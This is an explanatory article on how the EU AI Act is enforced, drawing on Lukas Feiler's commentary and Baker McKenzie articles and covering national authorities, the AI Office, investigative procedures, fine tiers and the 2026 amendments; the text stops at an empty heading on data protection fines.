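# Lukas Feiler on the governance, enforcement, penalties and timetable of the EU AI Act

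## Who is Lukas Feiler, and what has he written about enforcing the AI Act?

Lukas Feiler is a technology lawyer and a partner in the Vienna office of the international law firm Baker McKenzie. He wrote *The EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the Act), with Nikolaus Forgó, a professor of technology law at the University of Vienna, and the lawyer Michaela Nebel. The Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for others. National authorities and the European Commission enforce it, and companies that break it face fines. Feiler has also co-written short articles for companies on which parts of the Act apply when, with colleagues from several Baker McKenzie offices. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation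 (EU) 2026/1744, so some of what Feiler and his co-authors wrote describes an earlier version of the law.

### A litigator's career

As a student, Feiler wrote software and ran computer systems for employers in Vienna, Leeds and New York. He was also a trainee at the European Commission, according to Sigmund Freud University Vienna's *Faculty Law*. He earned his doctorate in law in 2011 and joined the Austrian bar in 2014. He now heads the commercial, data, intellectual property, technology and trade practice at Baker McKenzie's Vienna office and leads the office's AI Desk. He also teaches data protection law and AI law at two Viennese universities.

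Much of his practice is litigation. His profile on Baker McKenzie's website, *Dr. Lukas Feiler*, lists more than 25 cases against the data protection activist Max Schrems and his organisation noyb. Feiler appears before Austria's Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court, the EU's General Court and Court of Justice, and the Commission. Two matters in the profile involve questions that also arise under the Act. Feiler represented Google before the Court of Justice in case C‑376/22, which concerned which member state may regulate an online service used across the Union. According to the firm, the judgment reserved that authority to the state where the provider has its seat. He also represents a financial services company against a claim that it must disclose the logic of the AI it uses to detect money laundering.

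Legal 500, a directory that assesses law firms, likewise calls regulatory litigation a core strength of the Vienna practice and AI a key strategic focus. Feiler therefore writes about enforcement as someone who mostly defends companies against it. He has also acted for public bodies, including two Austrian regional governments facing 900 separate data protection proceedings, but readers can still expect him to view the Act much as a company trying to avoid penalties would.

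### The commentary

Feiler and colleagues published the book on 27 October 2025. It runs to 501 pages, and they address it to businesses that want initial guidance as well as to lawyers and judges. An introduction of seven chapters, fewer than forty pages in all, covers the whole Act. After it comes the text of the law, article by article, with notes. The contents page from Globe Law and Business, the publisher, puts enforcement in these places:

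| Part of the book | Subject | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, chapter 6 | Market surveillance, the AI Office, fines | 51 |
| Articles 64–70 | EU bodies and national authorities | 327 |
| Articles 74–94 | Control of AI systems, remedies, supervision of general-purpose models | 350 |
| Articles 99–101 | Penalties | 405 |
| Article 113 | Entry into force and dates of application | 432 |

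The notes on the articles in the table fill about 70 pages, including the text of the Act. Article 99, the main provision on fines, takes up five of those pages, compared with 22 for the list of banned practices in Article 5 and 40 for the definitions in Article 3. In October 2025 there was little practice on fines to comment on, because the Act's penalty rules had only begun to apply that August.

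On 19 November 2025, 23 days after the book was published, the Commission proposed the amendments that became the Digital Omnibus on AI. The book therefore explains the Act as first adopted. Most of the articles on enforcement survive, but a reader who takes a date from the notes on Article 113 needs to check it against the amended text.

Before the English book, Forgó and Feiler wrote a German commentary, *KI-VO: EU-Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, which Verlag Österreich published in 2024 at 656 pages, according to the University of Vienna's *List of Publications of Team Forgó and Team Eisenberger*. The English book appears to be a separate work rather than a translation, because Nebel did not co-write the German one and the university's record of the English book describes it as a first edition with English as its original language.

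Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke edited another English commentary with nearly the same title as Feiler's, *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). Many contributors wrote it, each covering a group of articles; Ziga Skorjanc and Kai Korte, for instance, wrote on Articles 28 to 34. Feiler is not one of its editors, but because Forgó also worked with him, a citation to "Forgó's commentary on the AI Act" could mean any of the three books.

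### The articles, and whose views they are

The three most relevant articles are on Baker McKenzie's website. *EU AI Act Published* (2024) set out the Act's original timetable on 12 July 2024, the day the Act was published in the EU's Official Journal. *EU AI Act First Deadlines Take Effect* (2025) covered the bans and the duty to give staff a working understanding of AI, both of which began to apply in February 2025. *Political Agreement Reached on Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) followed in May 2026, after Parliament and Council had agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

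Eleven people signed each of the first two articles and nine signed the third. Feiler's name comes first on the May 2026 article, which may mean he played a leading part in it, though firms order names for many reasons. The commentary's contents page does not assign individual articles of the Act to any of its three authors, so Feiler's reading of Article 99, for example, cannot be distinguished from Forgó's or Nebel's. The views in all these works therefore belong to Feiler and his co-authors jointly. His name on a work shows that he was willing to present its views to clients and readers, which carries some weight because he argues such points in court, but it does not show that he originated them.

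Feiler has also written shorter pieces in German. Baker McKenzie's *Beat König*, the profile of an associate in the same office, lists a January 2024 newspaper column by Feiler, König and Alexander Hofmann titled "AI Act: Regulierung mit wenig Treffsicherheit", roughly "regulation with poor aim". The title is blunter than the client articles. In August 2024 Feiler and König published an article on compliance priorities for Austrian companies.

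### Providers, deployers and the risk classes

A company's obligations under the Act depend first on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. If a retailer buys software to rank job applicants, the company that sells the software is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. The applicants have neither role, but the Act gives them some rights, such as the right to complain to an authority.

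The location of the vendor's office makes little difference. The Swiss law firm Homburger, in *EU AI Act Enters into Force on August 1, 2024* (2024), warned its clients that providers and deployers outside the EU may also have to comply. Under Article 25, a retailer that put its own brand on the ranking software, or substantially modified it, would take over the provider's duties.

The software must first be an AI system. Under the Act's definition, such a system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to rank highest does this, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, following a rule that a person wrote, does not.

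The Act then sorts systems by risk. In chapter 3 of their introduction, Feiler and his co-authors use five headings: prohibited systems, high-risk systems, generative and certain biometric systems with special transparency rules, other systems, and general-purpose models. The hiring software belongs with the high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or a toy that other EU law already regulates (Annex I), or because its field of use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment. Article 6 lets a provider argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exception never covers systems that profile people, and a program that scores applicants on their personal data normally does.

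Small changes to the product would move it, or part of it, into another category. If the vendor added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would apply. A chatbot that answered applicants' questions would have to make clear that they were talking to a machine. The spam filter on the retailer's recruitment inbox is an "other" system and has hardly any duties attached to it.

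The fifth heading differs from the others because it covers models, which are components of the systems people use. The July 2024 article from Baker McKenzie quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and suitable for building into many other products. Large language models are the familiar example. If the vendor rents such a model from another company and builds its ranking software on it, both companies are providers, but under different sets of rules. The model's developer has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and it answers to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The vendor has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

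The same article blurs this distinction by referring to general-purpose "systems" that present "systemic risk", whereas Articles 51 to 55 of the Act attach systemic risk to models. The commentary has one heading for duties regarding general-purpose models and another for general-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that will attempt almost any task. The difference matters in practice. If the retailer set up a general chatbot instead of the specialist software to rank its applicants, Article 25 could make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system.

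### The Act as product regulation

Chapter 2 of the introduction is titled "The AI Act as an instrument of product regulation". This description helps readers who expect a law like the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which governs what organisations do with personal data. EU product law governs things that companies sell, from toys to lifts. The legislature first sets general requirements, the manufacturer then shows before sale that its product meets them, and authorities check products on the market afterwards. The Act follows the same order for high-risk AI.

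Before first selling the ranking software, the vendor has to run a risk management process, control the quality of its training data, build in logging and human oversight, and write technical documentation and instructions for its customers. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. An independent testing organisation, called a "notified body", carries out the assessment for some products. For hiring software, Article 43 prescribes internal control, meaning the vendor examines its own quality management, documentation and development process. If satisfied that the system complies, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking familiar from electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database.

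The requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor will want to know what level that is for a program that ranks warehouse workers. The answer is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. These standards are voluntary, but the May 2026 article from Baker McKenzie explains that once the Commission has endorsed them, providers benefit from a presumption of compliance as far as they follow them. An authority that doubts the ranking software would then have to show why meeting the standard was not enough. The presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers, so the vendor still has to interpret any others. If suitable standards do not arrive, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications"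 with a similar effect.

In May 2026 the standardisation organisations had not yet finished these standards, and Feiler and his co-authors listed the extra time to finish them as one benefit of postponing the high-risk rules. Without standards, a provider has to guess what an authority will accept.

Another problem with this approach is that the Act overlaps with older product laws. A lift with an AI safety component has to satisfy both the law on lifts and the Act. The commentary covers the relationship between these laws in a short section in chapter 2 of the introduction, but the 2026 amendments changed it too. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes a new mechanism in Article 2(13) that lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where the sectoral law protects people equally well or better. The mechanism doesn't apply to the hiring software, because no older product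 law covers it.

The software also fits the product model less well than a lift does. Engineers can measure whether a lift stops level with the floor, but whether a ranking treats older applicants fairly depends on what one means by fair, and a technical standard can settle only part of that. Here the Act goes beyond ordinary product law by placing duties on the customer. The retailer must use the software according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant may also be able to demand an explanation of the software's part in the decision.

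After the sale, the vendor must keep monitoring the software's performance and report serious incidents. The market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on the market, can demand the documentation and order corrections. Because the vendor carried out its own conformity assessment, that authority may be the first outsider to examine the software.

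## Which authorities enforce the Act, and what can each of them do?

A national authority will normally examine the ranking software. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has also been the sole supervisor of some AI systems, mainly those that a developer builds on its own model and those inside the largest online platforms.

Feiler and his co-authors wrote their chapter on enforcement before that last change. Part 6.1 covers market surveillance of AI systems, and part 6.2 covers the AI Office as supervisor of model providers. Judging by the contents page from Globe Law and Business, they spend about three pages on which authority is responsible and about one page each on powers, procedure and the AI Office. That split suits the law, because a company has to work through several exceptions to find out which authority it answers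 to, while the powers vary much less.

### Who is responsible at national level

Article 70 requires every member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. A state can give both jobs to one body or divide them among many, but one market surveillance authority must be the single point of contact for the Act. The authorities must be independent and have enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the legislature kept these requirements in July 2026.

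For some high-risk systems the Act itself points to an authority. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the consolidated text of the main provision, leads to this division:

| High-risk system | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| AI in a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy | The authority that already checks that product |
| AI that a bank or insurer uses directly in its financial services | The national financial supervisor |
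| AI for law enforcement, border control, justice or elections | The data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions |
| AI that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Other systems, including hiring software | Whichever authority the state designates |

States may designate a different authority for the first two rows in appropriate circumstances, if they ensure that it coordinates with the usual one. The financial row covers only systems directly connected with a financial service, such as a bank's credit-scoring system. If the same bank used the ranking software to hire cashiers, its financial supervisor would probably not oversee that use, because recruitment has no such connection.

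The result is a very large number of authorities. The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that no single authority could handle every case, because AI is now part of so many products and services. The vendor of the ranking software may deal with only one authority in each country, but a company that sells AI for lifts, banks and police forces will deal with several, which may interpret the Act differently.

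### Complaints, documents and source code

Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, even if the system never affected them, and an investigation can begin with such a complaint. Complaints will be "an essential contribution" to effective enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. The right is rather weak, though, because the authority must take complaints into account but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under the GDPR, people can go to court if a data protection authority fails to handle their complaint. Unless national law adds something similar, an organisation such as noyb, Feiler's frequent opponent, would have less leverage under the Act.

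When the authority investigates a high-risk system, the vendor must give it full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data sets, as far as the authority needs them. Access can be remote, for example through a programming interface. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, gives the authority further powers, including to carry out unannounced inspections and buy samples under a cover identity.

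Source code has stronger protection. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the vendor's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This may matter little in practice for the ranking software, because an authority that suspects age discrimination could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and would probably learn more from the scores than from the code. Article 78 also obliges authorities to protect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it.

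Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Since the 2026 amendments, they have had to ask the market surveillance authority for them, and the authority must get them from the vendor where necessary. These bodies can still question companies directly if other laws give them that power. If the documents are not enough to determine whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

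### From suspicion to withdrawal

Suppose that in 2028, after the high-risk requirements have begun to apply, a 58-year-old applicant in Austria complains that the ranking software marks down older people. Under Article 79 of the Act, if the authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that the software presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the software complies with the whole Act. Because discrimination is at issue, it must also inform the equality body and cooperate with it.

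If the authority finds that the vendor never examined its training data for age bias, it must order the vendor to correct the software, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the system. The vendor normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues the order. The authority then sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if other applicable product law prescribes a shorter period. That is very little time to retrain and retest a ranking model, so the vendor might have to switch the ranking off during the repair. The vendor must also correct the software everywhere in the EU where it has supplied it.

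If the vendor does not act in time, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the software in Austria and notify the Commission and the other member states, including the vendor's arguments. The Commission and the other authorities then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a banned practice, such as inferring applicants' emotions from video interviews. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the software in their own markets too.

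If there is an objection, the Commission consults the authority and the vendor under Article 81 and decides within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a banned practice. If it approves the Austrian measure, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures; otherwise, Austria must lift its own. A vendor has good reason to contest the first national finding with full effort, because the consequences spread across the Union if the other authorities don't object.

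Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Article 83 covers formal defects, such as a missing CE marking, declaration of conformity or database entry. The authority first tells the provider to fix the defect, and restricts the system only if the defect persists.

### Systems that their provider considers low-risk

The vendor might also sell a tool that converts CVs into a uniform layout, and classify it as not high-risk under the exception for narrow procedural tasks. The vendor must then document that assessment and register the tool in the EU database, which authorities can use to choose which assessments to check.

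If an authority doubts the claim, it follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 80*. If it found, for instance, that the tool also ranks CVs with career gaps at the bottom, it would classify the tool as high-risk and set a deadline for full compliance. Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline or misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. A mistake made in good faith and corrected on time does not lead to a fine under that article. The vendor's written assessment is likely to be its best evidence of good faith, so the assessment should be detailed.

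### The AI Office and general-purpose models

The national authority has no power over the company that developed the language model that the ranking software uses. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission must entrust that work to the AI Office. The amendments of July 2026 did not change Articles 88 to 94, so the ten or so pages that Feiler and his co-authors wrote on them still apply to the current text.

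Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that a model provider has to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Before a formal request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are Union-wide dangers from the most capable models. For an evaluation, it can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

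Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request a reduction in systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights modelled on those that companies have under general market surveillance law.

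Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that these powers, along with the power to fine model providers, began to apply on 2 August 2026. The providers' duties had begun a year earlier. During that year, the AI Office could discuss compliance with developers but could not compel it.

National authorities and companies can both prompt the AI Office to act. Under Article 88, a market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where the authority's own work requires this. Article 75(3) provides a quicker route if the authority cannot finish investigating the ranking software because the model's developer withholds information. The AI Office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The vendor can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if the developer breaks the rules, because it is a "downstream provider",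 a company that builds a system on someone else's model. The rejected applicant has no equivalent right against the developer.

### The Board, the scientific panel and the advisory forum

The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote, prepares the agenda and provides the secretariat. The Board advises the Commission and the member states, shares expertise among authorities, and issues recommendations and opinions. It also runs a standing group where market surveillance authorities cooperate, which is the obvious place for them to settle differences in how they interpret the Act.

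The Board's influence comes from the Commission's duty to consult it on certain matters. For example, when the Commission assesses whether a code of practice for model providers is adequate, it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Board cannot investigate a company, order a product off the market or impose a fine. It also has no vote in the Article 79 procedure, where individual authorities or the Commission raise objections. A company therefore has little reason to write to the Board about a dispute, but the Board's publications are useful for learning how authorities are likely to interpret a term.

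The scientific panel has fewer formal tasks. The Commission selects its members for their technical expertise, and they must be independent of every AI provider. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. The AI Office does not have to intervene, but an alert can lead to a request for documents or an evaluation. Member states can also call on the panel's experts, though they may have to pay for them. This could help small national authorities without their own specialists.

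The advisory forum represents industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA and the three European standardisation organisations are permanent members. The forum meets at least twice a year. It may prepare opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them but, unlike the panel, it cannot issue alerts.

### Systems that moved to the AI Office in 2026

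Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could already supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) turned this into an exclusive power and extended it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, covers two groups:

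- AI systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider developed the model and the system, or where the two providers belong to the same undertaking (broadly, the same corporate group).
- AI systems that are themselves a very large online platform or search engine, or that form part of one. These are services that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

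The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for systems related to the products in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure and systems for the administration of justice. They also remain responsible for systems provided by "law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions", insofar as these fall under Article 74(6). That condition is badly drafted, because Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions. Read literally, it would leave the exception for police and border authorities without effect. The legislature presumably meant the condition to apply only to financial institutions. None of these exceptions applies to the second group.

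The exclusive power covers the provider, and a deployer only if it is the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. If the vendor of the ranking software rents its model from an unrelated company, the national authority supervises the software. If the model's developer sells its own hiring software, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the national authority still supervises the retailer that uses the software. The AI Office would supervise a ranking tool built into a designated professional network, whatever model the tool used.

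In May 2026 Feiler and his co-authors described this change in a single bullet point of a Baker McKenzie article. They wrote that the AI Office would gain stronger powers over certain systems, "including systems built on general-purpose models" and those embedded in very large platforms and search engines. This is correct, but it omits the requirement that the model and system come from the same provider or group. A client whose product merely runs on another company's model could therefore wrongly conclude that the AI Office now supervises it. The bullet point also doesn't mention that the power is exclusive. The commentary's two pages on Article 75 cover the old version, under its old heading, and are the part of the book's enforcement coverage that a reader most needs to replace.

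The new Articles 75a to 75d set out a procedure similar to the one in EU competition cases. The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority. During an inspection, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether the investigation is necessary. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can rule on the legality of the AI Office's decision. Before it finds an infringement, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file, subject to limits on confidential material. The company can offer binding commitments to end the case. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and infringements and name the company.

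National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system whose supervision has passed to it. They must give well-founded reasons, and the AI Office has four months to agree to act or explain why it won't. If it declines, Article 75 gives the national authority no power to step in. The European Parliament and Council justify the transfer by the reach of these systems and the need for coherent supervision. A company with one product in 27 countries will often prefer one supervisor. But enforcement against some of the most widely used AI products then depends on whether one office has the time and staff to pursue them.

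### Late authorities and scarce staff

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to publish contact details for their authorities. Many missed the deadline, and Germany's implementing act dates only from July 2026. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislature cites the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay did little immediate harm to the vendor of the ranking software, because the rules it most needs to discuss with an authority do not apply yet. But the bans and the transparency duties for chatbots do apply, and in a country without a working authority, a person who wants to complain about either has nowhere obvious to go.

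The AI Office's difficulty is hiring technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, told the publication that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. The pay gap matters most for model evaluations, where the AI Office has to judge the work of the companies it competes with for staff, and less for checking whether a chatbot tells people that it is a machine.

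As enforcement began in August 2026, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was hiring more staff for the AI Office. The amended Article 64 requires "adequate resources" for the office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount still depends on the EU budget. The office can recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules, but it first needs the staff to run the investigation.

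## How large are the fines, and how is the maximum worked out?

Article 99 of the Act sets three ceilings for fines, the highest being €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two figures, while small and medium-sized enterprises, which make up most companies in the EU, face the lower. Since July 2026 the lower figure has also applied to somewhat larger companies, except in fines for banned practices.

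Feiler and his co-authors cover fines in about a page of their introduction and again in their notes on Articles 99 to 101. The July 2026 amendment has since changed Article 99 but not Articles 100 and 101.

### The three tiers

The first tier, €35 million or 7%, applies to the practices that Article 5 bans. The vendor of the ranking software would risk a fine of this size by selling the feature that infers applicants' emotions, and the retailer would risk one by using it.

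The second tier, €15 million or 3%, covers breaches of the duties listed in Article 99(4). These are mainly the duties of providers, importers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems, along with those of notified bodies and the transparency duties for chatbots and generated content. A vendor that never checked its training data for age bias would fall into this tier. The current text, in the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*, adds the duties under Article 25(2) and (4). If the retailer puts its own brand on the software and so becomes its provider, the original vendor must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, and refusing now carries a second-tier fine.

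The third tier, €7.5 million or 1%, applies to giving a notified body or national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For example, a vendor might send the authority its test results but leave out the ones for older applicants.

Short summaries of the Act often mention only the first tier. A 2025 alert for employers, Baker McKenzie's *Austria*, discusses high-risk hiring software and then warns of fines of up to €35 million or 7%. An employer that failed to oversee such software properly would face a second-tier fine, with a maximum less than half as high.

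### Working out the ceiling

The percentage applies to the company's total turnover in the preceding financial year, including sales that have nothing to do with AI. It overtakes the fixed sum at the turnover where the two are equal:

- First tier: €35 million ÷ 7% = €500 million
- Second tier: €15 million ÷ 3% = €500 million
- Third tier: €7.5 million ÷ 1% = €750 million

A large company with a turnover of €600 million therefore uses the percentage in the first two tiers and the fixed sum in the third. These are the ceilings for four other companies:

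| Company and turnover | Banned practice | Listed duty | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |
| Large, €300 million | €35 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| Small mid-cap, €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| SME, €20 million | €1.4 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |

An SME has fewer than 250 employees and a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The new Article 99(6a) gives small mid-caps the lower figure in the second and third tiers only.

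The European Parliament and Council wanted to ease the transition from SME to small mid-cap, but the maximum fine in the first tier still rises sharply. For a banned practice, an SME with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million. Once it outgrows the SME definition, the maximum is €35 million. That is 29% of a year's turnover for the small mid-cap in the table, compared with a maximum of 7% for the €2 billion company.

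Read literally, the Act sets a maximum fine of zero for a start-up that had no turnover in the preceding year. An authority could still order its product off the market.

### From the ceiling to the actual fine

The Act sets no minimum fine. Article 99(7) lists ten factors that an authority should consider when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be.

If the Austrian authority wanted to fine the vendor after the 58-year-old applicant's complaint, it would consider how long the software had marked down older people, how many it affected and how much harm they suffered. It would also consider whether the vendor acted intentionally or negligently, and what technical and organisational precautions it had taken. A vendor that tested for age bias with a poor method should pay less than one that never tested.

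Cooperating with the authority and helping the rejected applicants afterwards would also count in the vendor's favour. So would reporting the problem, although here an applicant reported it first. The authority would also consider the vendor's size and market share, any money it made or saved through the breach, and fines that other authorities had already imposed. The Act gives these factors no weights and sets no starting amounts, so two authorities could reach very different fines on the same facts.

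A company would have a good argument that it can be fined under the AI Act only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Article 99 mentions intent and negligence only as a factor, which might suggest that fault is not required. But the GDPR is worded similarly, and the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (C‑807/21) in 2023 that a GDPR fine requires intent or negligence.

### Public bodies and EU institutions

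Each member state decides how far authorities can fine its own public bodies. A city that used the ranking software to hire staff might therefore be fined in one country but not in another. The GDPR gave member states a similar choice, and Austria exempted its public authorities from fines. An exempt city would still have to obey an order to stop using the software.

Article 100 lets the European Data Protection Supervisor fine the EU's own institutions. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, the maximum is €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for other breaches. The Supervisor must consider the institution's annual budget and any similar earlier breaches, and the fine must not stop the institution from working effectively. The money goes into the EU's general budget, which also finances most of these institutions, so publicity may deter them more than the amount.

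### Providers of general-purpose models

Article 101 lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can fine it for breaching its duties under the Act, withholding documents, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested. The same maximum applies to supplying false or misleading information, for which the vendor of the ranking software can be fined up to a third of that percentage.

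Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for small developers, because the SME rule in Article 99(6) covers only "each fine referred to in this Article". A developer with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a ceiling of €15 million for breaching the rules on models, but €0.6 million for breaching a listed duty for AI systems. The *FAQ* from RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, blurs this difference by including breaches of the rules on models in the second tier and then stating that SMEs get the lower amount in every category. The Commission must set proportionate fines, so a small developer should still not expect to pay the maximum.

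When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the developer made under a code of practice. Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows for each day a company fails to comply. The phrase seems to be left over from an earlier draft, because the article gives the Commission no power to impose such a payment on model developers.

### Fines from the AI Office

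The AI Office can impose such daily payments on the companies whose AI systems it has supervised since August 2026. Under the new Article 75c, it can use them to enforce an inspection, a formal request for information or an order to correct a system, among other things. Each daily payment is limited to 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The legislature presumably meant average daily turnover, which would make the limit about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion. Read literally, the text would also allow 5% of annual turnover, or €100 million a day.

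For one-off fines, the AI Office uses the three tiers of Article 99, but its second tier is wider. It covers a breach of any applicable provision of the Act, even one that Article 99(4) does not list, as well as disobeying the AI Office's orders or breaking a binding commitment. Companies may decline to answer a "simple request" from the AI Office, but if they answer with wrong information, they risk a third-tier fine.

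The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines under both Article 75c and Article 101. A company that appeals therefore risks a larger fine.

### Duties missing from the list

Article 99(4) omits several duties, including the duty in Article 4 to take measures on AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they work with. It also omits the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which a bank must carry out before using AI to score customers' creditworthiness, and the right to an explanation under Article 86.

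RTR concludes that the Act itself sets no fine for breaching Article 4. It adds that a company may still be liable under Austrian civil law if poorly trained staff cause damage, because Article 4 requires companies to train their staff. Poor training could also increase a fine for another breach, since authorities consider a company's organisational precautions.

National law can penalise breaches of Article 4. The original Article 99(1) required member states to lay down penalties for "infringements" of the Act, and the amended version refers to "any infringement". The new wording makes it harder for a state to leave Article 4 without any penalty, but the penalty can be a warning, and the Act sets no ceiling if a state chooses a fine. The same breach may therefore have different consequences in different countries. The consequences also depend on the supervisor. If the AI Office is responsible,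 the fine for a breach of Article 4 can be up to €15 million or 3%.

### Whose turnover counts

The percentage in Article 99 applies to the turnover of the "undertaking", but the article does not define the word. The law firm Covington (2025), writing for private equity investors, notes that the Act has no express rule on whether a parent company is liable for a subsidiary's fine. But the GDPR uses the same term, and the EU's data protection authorities interpret it there as in competition law, where an undertaking can be a whole corporate group. In 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed in *ILVA* (C‑383/23) that the maximum GDPR fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking.

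Suppose the vendor of the ranking software has a turnover of €20 million and belongs to a group with a turnover of €2 billion. The vendor would not qualify for the lower figure for SMEs, whichever turnover is used to calculate the fine, because the EU's definition of an SME counts the staff and turnover of companies under common control together. If only the vendor's own turnover counted, its maximum fine for breaching a listed duty would be €15 million. If the group's turnover counted, the maximum would be €60 million.

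The amended Article 75 supports reading "undertaking" as the whole group. It refers to several providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which makes sense only if one undertaking can include several companies. One argument against this reading is that the GDPR's recitals refer expressly to the competition law concept of an undertaking, while the Act's recitals do not. A subsidiary should still plan on the basis of the group's turnover. It is less certain that an authority could make the parent pay, because that requires a rule on liability as well as a way to calculate the maximum fine.

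### A second fine under data protection law

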